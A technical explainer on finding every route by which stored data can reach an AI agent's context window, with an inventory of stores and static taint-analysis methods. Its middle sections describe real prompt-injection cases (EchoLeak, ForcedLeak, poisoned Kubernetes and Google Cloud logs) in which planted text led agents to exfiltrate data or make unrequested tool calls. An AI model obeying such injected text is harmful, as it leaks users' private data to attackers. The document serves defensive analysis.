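# Discovering Which Stored Data Can Flow into an AI Agent's Context Window

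## How stored data reaches an agent's context window

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as file readers, search engines or email clients. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself keeps no memory between calls. On each call, the surrounding software sends it text, and the output depends on that text and on the model's training.

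The context window is all the text that a language model receives in one call: instructions, conversation history, tool descriptions, tool results and loaded data. Engineers also use the term for the maximum size of that text. Much of the text was written before the current conversation and comes from a store, which is any place where data outlives the session that wrote it, such as a memory file, a database table, a document index, a log or a mailbox. A context path is a route from one store to the context window, including every step that copies or changes the data.

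A developer who wants to know what can influence an agent, or which private records it could disclose, needs a list of its context paths. This list is hard to compile because the text of a single call comes from many places, and the developer's own code may refer to only some of them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The program takes the user's request, builds a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model returns a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. When the user replies,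 the program sends the earlier conversation again along with the new message.

Stored text enters the context window before the first tool call. Codex takes its base instructions from a file specified in the user's configuration or from a default text for the model in use. It then adds a description of what the agent may do on the machine, optional developer instructions from the configuration file, "user instructions" gathered from several sources, and a note of the current folder and shell. Codex adds the user's typed message after these. OpenAI's server adds a system message whose content the Codex program does not control.

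More stored data enters the context window as the agent works. In one of Bolin's examples, the model requests a command that prints a project's README file, and the text of that file becomes part of the next prompt. The text stays in later prompts until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction. In early versions of Codex, the model wrote a summary as the substitute. Current versions call an OpenAI service that returns a list of items, one of them encrypted. Because of the encrypted item, a developer who logs every request Codex sends still cannot read everything the model receives.

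In some agents, the software also searches a document collection for passages relevant to the request and places them in the context before the model produces anything. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) includes this as an optional step in the loop, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Other agents fetch passages only through tool calls.

### Hosts, clients and servers

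Many tools come from outside the agent program. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. It is now a common standard. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application, which controls which connections are allowed and combines the context they return. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to the host through its client, and it may run on the same machine or remotely at another company.

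Connecting a server is enough to change the context. Bolin's sample prompt lists the name and description of a weather server's tool alongside Codex's built-in tools, so the model receives them even if it never requests a forecast.

The Model Context Protocol also splits the information needed to trace a context path between the server and the host. A server receives only the information it needs for its task, while the full conversation stays with the host. This helps protect privacy but makes paths harder to map. Tracing a whole path requires the server's code, to see which store a result came from, and the host's code, to see where the result enters the prompt. The protocol's documentation can't show how a host uses the result, because the protocol leaves each application to manage the context it receives. For an opaque tool, whose code the developer cannot read, only the inputs and outputs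 are visible.

The July 2026 version of the protocol is stateless. It abolished sessions, so every request carries all the protocol information a server needs to handle it. But a server may still keep data between calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The recommended method is for a tool to return a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an argument in a later call. A server that follows the stateless protocol may therefore have access to a large store, and the key to a stored record may itself pass through the context window.

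### Data and instructions in one sequence

Software labels the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt has one of four roles, which are system, developer, user and assistant in decreasing order of priority. The role indicates how much weight the content should carry, but the model still receives a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. The roles also do not reliably show where content came from. For example, Codex gives the "user instructions" it gathers from storage the same role as the request the user has just typed.

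The model isn't guaranteed to respect such labels. Current LLMs "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text where an LLM will read it and follow it as an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the problem to the fact that LLMs can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data.

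Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately. Prompts have no such separation, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that defenders may never fully eliminate prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports.

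Filters reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to delete from tool outputs any words that instruct an AI system. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks, the better of its two versions cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%. The filter covers only tool outputs, so a memory file that the software loads at the start of a session would bypass it. Even a developer with a good filter therefore needs to know which route each piece of data takes.

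### A formal model of context

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into sessions, numbered *s*, and the steps within each session, numbered *t*. The conversation disappears when a session ends, so information can affect a later session only if some trace of it was stored.

What it leaves behind is in the persistent state, *P*: everything that can survive the session and that a later one could access, including memories, document indexes, files, databases and whatever the agent's tools keep. At each step the system accesses some part of it:

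*p* = Access(*P*)

The software then builds the context, *C*:

*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

*A* is the mechanism that assembles the context, *I* is the system or developer instructions, *H* is the history of the current session, *p* is the stored data accessed at this step, and *q* is the current input. Every term except *A* and *I* carries the indices *s* and *t* in the full notation because it can change between steps.

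The distinction between *P* and *p* is central to the model. An agent may have a million documents in *P* and three paragraphs in *p*. In Xie and colleagues' account of security, *P* determines what information can survive, and *p* determines which of it can influence a particular call. Mapping context paths means working out everything *p* could contain, over all the sessions and steps the agent might run, and how each piece would get there. Watching a single session reveals only the values *p* took in that session.

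Real programs don't keep the formula's slots separate. Developers often insert a stored value, such as a customer's name, into the text of the instructions. That value originates as *p* but becomes part of *I*, so anyone who treats the system prompt as fixed text will overlook it. Data also moves between slots over time. A file that enters as *p* at one step is part of *H* at the next, so anyone inspecting later calls has to include the history.

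Software can load stored data unconditionally, placing it in the context every session, or conditionally, adding it only if a search, file read or tool call fetches it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does both. It puts instruction files named CLAUDE.md into the context at the start and uses search tools to find other files as needed. Brodt and colleagues similarly distinguish "retrieval-independent" from "retrieval-dependent" persistence, but they tie the first to an application's internal memory and the second to external data. These categories don't always match conditional and unconditional loading, since an agent that searches its own memory and loads only the matching entries is loading internal memory conditionally.

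### From injection to activation

Xie and colleagues divide attacks that outlast a session into four stages. In injection, hostile text enters the system through an ordinary interface, such as a message or a web page the agent reads. In persistence, the text or something derived from it remains in the persistent state after the session ends. In incorporation, it re-enters the context in a later session through the normal mechanisms that build the context. In activation, it changes the model's output or the agent's actions as the attacker intended.

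Harmless data also passes through the first three stages. A customer mentions a phone number, the agent saves it in a note, and the note appears in the context a week later. A map of context paths shows whether data can reach the context, which is the incorporation stage. It doesn't show whether the model will act on that data, which belongs to the activation stage. It makes sense to treat the two stages separately, as Xie and colleagues did when they measured them in their experiments.

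Activation depends on the model, the wording of the data and the task. A new model may follow a sentence that the old one ignored, even if the agent's code hasn't changed. Incorporation depends much more on software that a developer can inspect, although the model's tool calls determine what conditional loading fetches. Some harms also need no hostile instruction. For example, if one customer's address is in the context during another customer's session, the model can repeat it by mistake. Mapping incorporation alone will list many paths that never cause trouble, so someone still has to judge which ones matter.

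The delay between writing and reading has a precedent in web security. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing code, the website saves it, and a later visitor's browser runs the code as part of the page. Xie and colleagues compare their attack to this one because in both cases the attacker can leave long before the damage occurs. The website's database corresponds to the agent's store, the code that builds the page corresponds to *A*, and the browser corresponds to the model.

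The parallel with scripts stored on websites is imperfect. A website can encode a comment so that the browser displays it without running it, but no comparably dependable encoding exists for a prompt. A script also has to reach the browser as working code, whereas an instruction can still influence a model after being paraphrased. If the agent has summarised or indexed the original, the wording may be gone, and a search for the exact text would then miss the path.

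The two-stage pattern of a second-order flow carries over. A program writes data to a store, then later reads it back and uses it somewhere sensitive. The similar phrase "second-order prompt injection" needs care because security researchers have used it in more than one sense. AppOmni, a security company, applied it to an attack on ServiceNow's workplace agents in which text in a support ticket led a harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) repeated that usage. Das and colleagues use "second-order attacks" to mean injections aimed at the model that screens for injections, which need not involve a store. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* uses the clearer term "stored prompt injection" for hostile text that sits in stored user data until an LLM reads it.

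### Six paths in a support agent

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a software company runs an agent to help its customer support staff. The agent has exactly six context paths, labeled P1 to P6. These labels are unrelated to the *P* of the formal model.

| Path | Stored data | How it reaches the context | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Memory file | The agent program loads the file every session | Unconditional |
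| P2 | Ticket text | A local tool returns it | Conditional |
| P3 | Help articles | A vector search returns them | Conditional |
| P4 | Application logs | A vendor's closed remote server returns them | Conditional |
| P5 | Customer's display name | The agent program inserts it into the system prompt | Unconditional |
| P6 | Ticket text | The agent summarises it into the memory file and reads the file in a later session | Conditional, then unconditional |

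The developer can read the code of the local tool behind P2. P3 uses a vector search, which represents texts as lists of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's, so the articles it retrieves depend on the question. The vendor's server in P4 is an opaque tool. In P5, the instructions contain a stored value, a display name that the customer chose.

P6 ends with the same file read as P1, but it needs its own entry because it records how a customer's words can get into the memory file, in altered form, and so reach sessions unrelated to the original ticket. P1 records only that the memory file reaches the context. For P6 to occur, the agent has to open the ticket and write a summary, but from then on the summary loads every time.

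Program analysis has standard terms for this kind of problem. A source is a place where tracked data enters the analysis, and a sink is a place whose inputs the analysis checks. In the support agent, the sources are the reads from the six rows' stores, and the main sink is the context window. Taint is a mark that records where data came from, and the analysis copies it to anything derived from that data. If ticket text is marked "customer", the summary and the memory file on path P6 should carry that mark too. It is hard to decide whether data should keep its mark after a model rewrites it.

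Recall and precision measure how good a map is. Recall is the share of real paths that a method finds, and precision is the share of its reported paths that are real. Suppose the developer reads the agent's code and reports five paths: P1, P2, P3, P5 and a route from a billing table that belongs to a feature nobody can switch on. The first four are real, out of six real paths in total, so recall is 4/6, or 67%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%.

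A more cautious method might assume that any tool can return any data it can access, and that any text the model reads can end up in anything it writes. This is called over-approximation, and it reports every flow that might happen, along with some that cannot. If it reports twelve paths, including all six real ones, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 50%. That is often a good tradeoff for a security review, because a false path takes some time to rule out, while a missed one stays open without anyone knowing.

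These figures are easy to calculate only because the example fixes the number of real paths at six. In a working agent, nobody knows how many real paths exist. A developer can estimate precision by checking the reported paths one at a time, but recall also depends on real paths that no one has found yet.

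## Listing the stores and the points where they are read

Mapping context paths starts with a table that has one row for every store whose contents could reach the agent. Each row records who can write to the store, what reads it, whether it is loaded always or only under certain conditions, and where its data appears in the context. Software that automatically lists an agent's components can produce a first draft of the table.

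The columns resemble the categories Xie and colleagues use for attacks that outlast a session: where the hostile text came from, where it persisted and how it got back into the context. Within conditional loading, they also separate searches, which depend on how well the data matches a query, from file reads and tool calls, which depend on which action the model requests.

The "who can write" column should name people as well as programs. A web server writes its own log, but visitors to the site choose some of the words in it. The last column matters because some parts of a prompt carry more weight than others. If an agent copies a line from an email into a memory file, and the software loads that file into the system prompt, the line carries more weight than it did in the email.

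The table below gives one example of each common class of store. OpenClaw and Hermes are personal assistants that keep their memory in files. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's documents and mail, Salesforce Agentforce with its customer records, and Google's Gemini Cloud Assist with its cloud computing services.

| Store | Who can write | What reads it | Loading | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
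| Memory and workspace files: OpenClaw's MEMORY.md | User, agent, background jobs | Startup code | Unconditional, with exceptions | System prompt |
| Session history: OpenClaw's past conversations | Anyone who has talked to the agent, and the agent | History and search tools | Conditional | Tool result |
| Document index: SharePoint files in Copilot | Staff with edit rights | Copilot's retrieval system | Conditional | Retrieved passages |
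| Application records: sales leads in Agentforce | Anyone who fills in the web form | The Agentforce agent | Conditional | Retrieved record |
| Email and calendars: an inbox connected to OpenClaw | Anyone who knows the address | Email tool, on request or on a schedule | Conditional | Tool result |
| Logs: Google Cloud logs | Anyone who can reach a public service | Gemini Cloud Assist | Conditional | Prompt for the log summary |
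| Repository text: a project's AGENTS.md in Hermes | Anyone who can change the project | Startup code | Unconditional within that project | Start of the session's context |
| Tool descriptions and skills: an OpenClaw skill | The skill's author | Prompt builder, then file reader | Description unconditional, full text conditional | System prompt, then tool result |
| Messages from other agents: an OpenClaw sub-agent's report | The other agent, and the authors of whatever it read | Session tools | Conditional | Message or tool result |

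### Files and history

OpenClaw keeps an agent's files in a folder called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software puts several of these files into the system prompt at the start of a session, including AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (persona), USER.md (a profile of the user) and MEMORY.md (long-term memory). *ZoneClaw* (2026) models the starting context as *C*₀ = *W* ∥ *u*, the workspace memory *W* followed by the user's instruction *u*. The agent can edit the files in *W*, so each session can change the starting context of the next.

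*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts OpenClaw's persistent files into three groups: knowledge (MEMORY.md), identity (the persona, user profile and operating rules) and capability (skills). All three need rows, though it's easy to count only the file with "memory" in its name.

A file's name and location don't show how it loads. OpenClaw's daily notes, for example, are mostly available only through search, but OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that today's and yesterday's notes load automatically when the user starts a fresh session with a reset command. MEMORY.md nominally always loads, but the software truncates the loaded copy if the file is too long and omits the file if the software's records mark it as untrusted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that MEMORY.md loads in private sessions but never in group chats. The loading column therefore needs to state the actual condition, which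 often takes more than one word.

Instructions can also make conditional loading nearly unconditional. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents whose software injects AGENTS.md, which contains an instruction to read SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and the daily logs as the first action. A developer who looked only at the startup code would classify those files as conditional, although the agent is supposed to read them every time.

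The agent can read session history in more than one way. OpenClaw keeps the history in a database, and the agent can request cleaned-up excerpts through a history tool. If the user has enabled session indexing, an ordinary memory search can also return passages from old conversations. Tool calls may create another store. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, a 2026 study of OpenClaw-style agents, describes a local log of every tool call and its arguments. An agent with general access to the file system may be able to open that log later.

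### Outside text, skills and other agents

Email differs from most office data because strangers can write to it without permission. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, point out that anyone who knows a user's address can deliver text to an agent that reads the inbox. OpenClaw-style agents can read mail without being asked, during a scheduled run called a "heartbeat" that carries out standing tasks such as checking for urgent messages. The inventory should list the heartbeat as a separate reader, because it may run while nobody is watching. Calendars have the same weakness, since an invitation places a stranger's text in them. Brodt and colleagues include a 2025 attack on Google Assistant that began with a calendar invitation.

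Code repositories hold instructions as well as code. Hermes loads the current project's AGENTS.md file into its context at the start of a session, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. Downloading someone else's project can therefore add an unconditional store. Other repository text, such as source files and bug reports, usually enters the context only when the agent opens it.

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a task. Users can install them from public marketplaces. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its system prompt contains a short description of every tool but only the metadata of each skill. A skill therefore needs one entry for its metadata and another for its full text. *Your Agent, Their Asset* notes that a skill's scripts run on the computer without the model reading them first. A script's code may therefore never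 enter the context, even though its output does.

Agents can also read one another's text. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined a June 2026 version of OpenClaw, found tools for starting sub-agents, sending them messages and reading session histories. A sub-agent of the same agent works in its parent's folder, so both see later changes to a shared file. An attachment passed to a sub-agent is a copy, so it keeps the old text even if someone later corrects or deletes the original.

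### Retrieval-dependent and retrieval-independent persistence

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence, which differ in how reliably hostile text returns. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text is in a document, email or calendar entry and returns only when a query leads the application to fetch it, so they call its return probabilistic. They call the return guaranteed in retrieval-independent persistence, where the text is in long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", and comes back whatever the user asks.

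Their table of 36 incidents and studies lists nine retrieval-dependent cases and six retrieval-independent ones. One other case persisted in a Git repository, and another persisted only within a session. They record no persistence for the remaining 19.

A store belongs in the inventory even if the attack that used it is one of those 19. The table lists no persistence for an attack on GitHub Copilot through a GitHub issue (a bug report or request posted to a project), but it lists retrieval-dependent persistence for an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that also came through a GitHub issue. Brodt and colleagues were classifying attacks, so attacks through the same kind of store can fall into different categories. An issue outlives the session that created it, so it counts as a store in both cases.

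"Guaranteed" is also a little too strong for memory files, because length limits and session types affect MEMORY.md. "Probabilistic" can still mean likely. In tests of five models on an OpenClaw-like system, Xie and colleagues found that stored hostile text re-entered the context of a later session 86.3% of the time on average. Those tests paired each stored text with a later request designed to evaluate it, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday use, but it does show that a conditional row can matter as much as an unconditional one.

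An attacker can also make retrieval more likely by sending a long email that covers many subjects. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that a search system may split a long email into passages and index each one separately. The email can then match many unrelated questions. For stores that outsiders can write to, it's safer to assume that retrieval will eventually happen.

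### Four stores that outsiders could write to

Logs are probably the easiest store to overlook, because most people think of them as program output meant for engineers. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software, groups programs into "pods" and keeps a log of what the programs in each pod print. The mcp-server-kubernetes package lets an agent manage Kubernetes and read those logs. OSV's *GHSA-gjv4-ghm7-q58q* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-53355, describes how text in a pod's log could lead the model to request a second tool call that the user never asked for. The writer was any program running in a pod, the store was the log, and the reader was the package's log tool.

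The advisory classifies the problem as command injection because the server inserted tool arguments into system commands without checking them. Version 2.5.0 fixed that bug, but the recommended repair dealt only with how the server runs commands, so text from the logs could still reach the model. A later advisory for the same server, CVE-2026-47250, describes a different flaw that also starts with the logs. According to GitLab, testers confirmed the full attack using real pod logs, with Claude Haiku as the agent.

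A stranger could write to Google's cloud logs. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to engineers, was reading raw log text as well as metadata. Web requests carry a field that identifies the visitor's browser. The sender can put anything in that field, and Google's platform copied it into the log. Tenable named ten Google Cloud services through which an outsider without an account might get text into the logs this way. The engineer didn't have to select the hostile entry, because a general question about why an app was failing for some users could lead the assistant to look through the logs.

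Tenable found a second overlooked store in the same family of products. Gemini's search personalisation feature read the user's search history. A malicious website could add entries to that history when the user visited, though most users would assume it contained only their own searches.

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets companies collect enquiries through a form on their websites, and each submission becomes a customer record. Noma Security found that an attacker could put instructions in the form, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The Agentforce agent read them later when it processed the record. The flaw, named ForcedLeak, affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). The form was public by design, but once submissions were stored as internal records,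 the fact that strangers had written them was lost.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let text from outside a company direct how Copilot used data from inside it. Only a company's employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential files. Ravia's team showed that one email could cause Copilot to send private data to an attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft's filters for injected instructions missed the email because its wording addressed a human reader. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

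At least three of these repairs dealt with what happens after data reaches the model. The Kubernetes server got safer command handling. Google stopped its log summaries from displaying clickable links. Salesforce restricted the web addresses to which its agents can send output, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that users were advised to check existing leads for unusual submissions. These measures reduce the harm, but the agent still reads the store, so a developer should keep its row in the inventory even after the vendor has patched the attack that revealed it.

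### How the inventory goes wrong

Listing connectors instead of stores is a common mistake. Copilot reaches company data through one service, Microsoft Graph, but Ravia lists several stores behind it, including the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Strangers can write to the mailbox, while an internal site may accept changes only from a few employees. A single row for Microsoft Graph would hide this difference, which made EchoLeak possible.

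File patterns cause the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenClaw can import memories from other coding assistants, and for Claude Code it looks in the memory folder of every project on the computer. The imported files don't load at startup, but the agent can search them, so notes from a forgotten project may turn up in an unrelated conversation. OpenClaw also collects skills from several standard folders and any extra folders named in its settings, so the developer has to check each one.

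Permissions are another source of missing rows. An agent often uses an account set up for a person or a whole service, and that account can usually open more than the agent's task requires. In CVE-2026-47250, the stolen token carried all the permissions of the operator's service account. The inventory should start from everything the account can open, including stores that seem unrelated to the agent's job. Otherwise the list will reflect what the developer meant the agent to read. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a related point about EchoLeak and a similar attack on ChatGPT's research tool, in which receiving email, retrieving authorised documents and browsing the web each look legitimate on their own.

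OpenClaw has two features, both on by default, that write to memory without a request. Before the software shortens a long conversation, it runs a hidden turn in which the agent saves important points to a daily note. A scheduled process called "dreaming" later moves selected material from short-term memory into MEMORY.md, which loads at startup. It skips material that OpenClaw has marked as untrusted. Even if the developer wrote no memory code, the agent therefore moves text from a conditional store to an unconditional one.

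Default settings affected EchoLeak too, although accounts of them differ. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page from the same research group, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and mentions an option to make Copilot disregard external email. If a company had never looked for that option, external email belonged in its inventory of data Copilot could read, even if the company didn't know it.

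Defaults also change between releases. One version of OpenClaw's runtime documentation lists six files that the software loads at the start of a session, and another version adds TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md. The inventory should therefore give the software version it describes. A developer can check part of the inventory against the running program with commands such as OpenClaw's /context list, which shows the size of each workspace file and how much of it the software loaded.

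Inspecting the context in a single turn may not reveal every store that can feed it. OpenClaw can also recall project information automatically, but it allows only one second to prepare that information. If the store responds too slowly, the turn goes ahead without it, and this can happen several turns in a row.

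## Matching writes to reads across a data store

An inventory lists the stores, but not the code that writes to or reads from each one. Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can find much of that code. Security researchers have used it since at least 2014 to find second-order flows in websites, mostly ones written in PHP. They were looking for flaws such as stored cross-site scripting (stored XSS), but their method of matching writes to later reads also works for some of the stores that feed an agent.

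### Why taint tracking stops at the database

Suppose the support agent's ticket system contains this code, in two separate files:

```python
# submit_ticket.py: runs when a customer sends the web form
text = form["body"]
db.run("INSERT INTO tickets (id, body) VALUES (?, ?)", ticket_id, text)

# open_ticket.py: runs later, when the agent calls the ticket tool
row = db.run("SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", ticket_id)
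return row["body"]
```

The INSERT command writes a row to the table `tickets`, and the SELECT command reads it back. A taint analysis marks `form["body"]` as customer data, copies the mark to `text` and follows it into the INSERT. It can't follow the data any further, because the two files share no variables and neither calls the other. The data passes between them through the database, which is outside the code, so when the analysis reaches `row["body"]`, it has no record of where the value came from.

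The developer could mark everything read from a database as untrusted. This rule would cover every database path, but the map would no longer show who wrote the data, so a price list that only employees can edit would look the same as a customer's ticket.

The question marks in the code guard against SQL injection by sending the text separately from the SQL statement, but the database still stores the text unchanged and returns it to the agent later. Code that meets the usual standards of database security can therefore still contain a context path.

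### The method of Dahse and Holz

*Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Dahse and Holz, 2014) introduced the first automated static analysis for second-order flaws. The analysis relies on programs usually referring to stored data by name. The name is a table and column in a database, a file name on a disk, or a session key in session data (what a website remembers about one visitor between page requests). If two pieces of code use the same name, data can pass between them.

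The analysis collects every write in the program, noting the location's name and whether an outsider can control the value. It also collects every read, noting the location and where the value goes next. It then compares the two lists and reports a flow only if one piece of code writes tainted data to a location and another reads from the same location and uses the data somewhere sensitive without cleaning it first. In the ticket example, the write and the read both name `tickets.body`, the written value comes from a customer, and the value read goes to the agent. The comparison has to wait until both lists are complete because the code that reads a location may come before the code that writes to it.

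Dahse and Holz found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular web applications, including the conference submission systems HotCRP and OpenConf. They also analyzed applications that other researchers had already examined and found several critical flaws that the earlier work had missed.

A recent tool has a more explicit matching rule. Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete (2026), in *TaintRadar*, represent a PHP program as a graph whose edges show how data moves through the code. They add an edge from a write *q*₁ to a read *q*₂ when three conditions hold:

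- *t*₁ = *t*₂: both queries use the same table.
- *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ≠ ∅: the sets of columns they use overlap.
- Both queries are unsafe.

A write is unsafe if it puts an uncleaned value into a column that can hold text. A read is unsafe unless every column it returns has a harmless type, such as a whole number or a date, or unless the query applies a harmless function, such as counting rows. Once an edge links the write to the read, the usual search for a route from source to sink can cross the database.

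Rizk and colleagues illustrate the rule with a page that saves blog comments and another that displays them. The saving page converts the user's ID to an integer, encodes the special characters in the comment's title and stores the comment itself unchanged. The displaying page reads all three columns and prints them. Only the comment can carry a working script, so the tool should report one stored XSS path.

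The answer changes if an agent reads the same table. The encoded title could carry an instruction to a model because its words are still readable. Even the user ID matters if the developer wants to know which private records the agent could disclose. A map of context paths should therefore keep the conditions on tables and columns but drop the condition on safety. This makes the list longer, since all three columns then count as paths.

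### Wrappers and queries built at run time

Matching by name works only if the analysis can find the name. Here is the ticket system again, written in a style that is at least as common:

```python
# submit_ticket.py
ticket = Ticket(ticket_id)
ticket.body = form["body"]
ticket.save()

# open_ticket.py
table = settings["ticket_source"]      # "tickets" on the live system
row = db.run("SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = ?", ticket_id)
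return row["body"]
```

The data moves as before, but the first file now contains no SQL because `save()` is a wrapper, a function that hides the database command inside other code. An analysis that recognises only the language's built-in database functions won't count the call to `save()` as a write. In the second file, the program builds the query as it runs, taking the table's name from a settings file. The analysis can either skip this read and miss the path, or treat every table as a possible source. If the database has 40 tables, only one of those 40 possible sources is real.

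Both problems affected Dahse and Holz's 2014 method. In *STaint* (2025), Ji, Cao and He point out that the tool recognises only built-in functions and depends on finding SQL text in the code. In their example from Corebos, a customer management system, the code copies a first name from a web request into a user object and calls `save("Users")`, which writes to the `first_name` column of the `vtiger_users` table. Another page reads the whole table and prints the names. No SQL command appears where the program saves the name, so a tool that looks for one finds the read but not the write.

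Developers often put all their wrappers in one part of a program, called a data access layer. *Splendor* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the first static tool for finding stored XSS in applications that have one. Instead of requiring a complete SQL command, Splendor looks for tokens (individual words in the code) that suggest a database operation and the table or column involved. It then joins the path that ends in a write to the path that starts at a matching read. Splendor was correct about 91.3% of the database reads it identified and 82.6% of the writes. Both ends of a path must be correct, which would happen about 75% of the time if the errors were independent. Splendor also found 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

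Splendor still misses the flow in Corebos. It identifies likely database functions by how often the program calls them, and `save` isn't among the three most frequent. Ji and colleagues note that even if it were, the call contains no word such as INSERT or UPDATE for Splendor to match.

### Using a language model to recognise reads and writes

STaint gives this part of the job to a language model, GPT-4, and leaves the tracing of data to conventional analysis. It works in four phases:

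1. Conventional taint analysis traces data forward from user input and backward from sensitive operations. This produces halves of paths that might meet at a database.
2. The model receives the name, comments and source code of each custom function on those half-paths and classifies it as a database read, a write, both or neither.
3. For each call to such a function, the model receives the surrounding code and the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. It then names the table and columns that the call uses.
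4. The tool pairs writes with reads of the same column and checks each pair.

The check in the last phase handles queries that fetch more than the program uses. When a query reads every column, STaint marks only the column the outsider could have written, as if the program had just assigned a tainted value to it. It then reruns the taint analysis from there and drops the pair if the mark doesn't reach a sensitive operation. The model then searches the code for functions that would make the data harmless.

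In ten PHP applications, STaint found 56 real second-order paths and reported 8 false ones, a precision of 87.5%. Seven of the 56 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed four of those when the paper appeared. On the five applications that both tools analysed, STaint found 45 real paths and Splendor found 20, with six false reports each. Most of the difference came from osCommerce, an online shop program in which STaint found 25 paths and Splendor found 7. STaint still found more on the other four, 20 to 13. Ji and colleagues took Splendor's figures from its published paper because its complete source code wasn't available. These figures don't show how many real paths either tool missed.

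STaint needs the database's schema, and only about 30% of PHP applications come with a file that defines it. For the rest, the researchers had to install and run the program by hand and copy the schema out. This requirement makes it hard to analyse thousands of other people's programs, but it should be a small obstacle for a developer mapping their own agent, who can usually query the database for its schema.

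The search for cleaning functions needs more care. In one case, GPT-4 correctly dismissed a path because a function removed everything except letters, digits and spaces from a forum post's subject and then turned the spaces into dashes, which would stop any script from running. But an English sentence would only end up with dashes between its words, and a language model could probably still read it. A developer who adapts STaint should remove GPT-4's check for cleaning functions or rewrite it for prompts.

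### How many paths the matching adds

Joining writes to reads can greatly increase the number of reported paths. Rizk and colleagues ran TaintRadar on seven applications with and without its database edges. It reported 2,044 possible XSS paths in total without the edges and 8,111 with them. The increase varied widely between applications. A student portal went from 137 paths to 4,373, while a project management program stayed at 1,556.

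These totals include false positives and count the same problem many times. In a blood bank system, adding database edges increased the number of paths the tool found from zero to 36. All 36 belonged to one previously unreported vulnerability, which let an attacker fill six fields of one table. For a map of context paths, it makes sense to merge the reports for each column and reader before review, because the developer needs to know that the column reaches the agent but rarely needs every route through the code.

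The 30 new vulnerabilities TaintRadar found across 19 applications are weak evidence for its database matching, because 27 of them were SQL injections, which it finds without using its database edges. TaintRadar also doesn't cover second-order SQL injection, in which a program reads a stored value and builds a new query from it. Queries whose table or column names exist only at run time are still a problem 12 years after Dahse and Holz's work.

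### Agent stores with named fields

The method transfers best to stores where the code names what it reads. Customer records, tickets and settings are usually in ordinary database tables, and the matching works the same whether the value ends up on a web page or in a prompt. The developer changes the sink so that the analysis looks for reads whose results go into a tool's output or the text of the instructions. The analysis needs the code for both the write and the read, so if an MCP server runs the SELECT, that server's code has to be included. For an email inbox, the write happens on a stranger's computer, so the developer should mark every read of the inbox as tainted without looking for a matching write.

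Some agent memory systems also have names that can be matched. LangGraph, a popular agent framework, lets a program save a memory under a namespace and a key. The namespace is a list of labels, such as a user's ID followed by "memories", and the key identifies an item within it. According to LangChain, which publishes the framework, every LangGraph store must support looking up an item by its exact key. A write matches a read that uses the same namespace and key, just as it would if both used the same table column.

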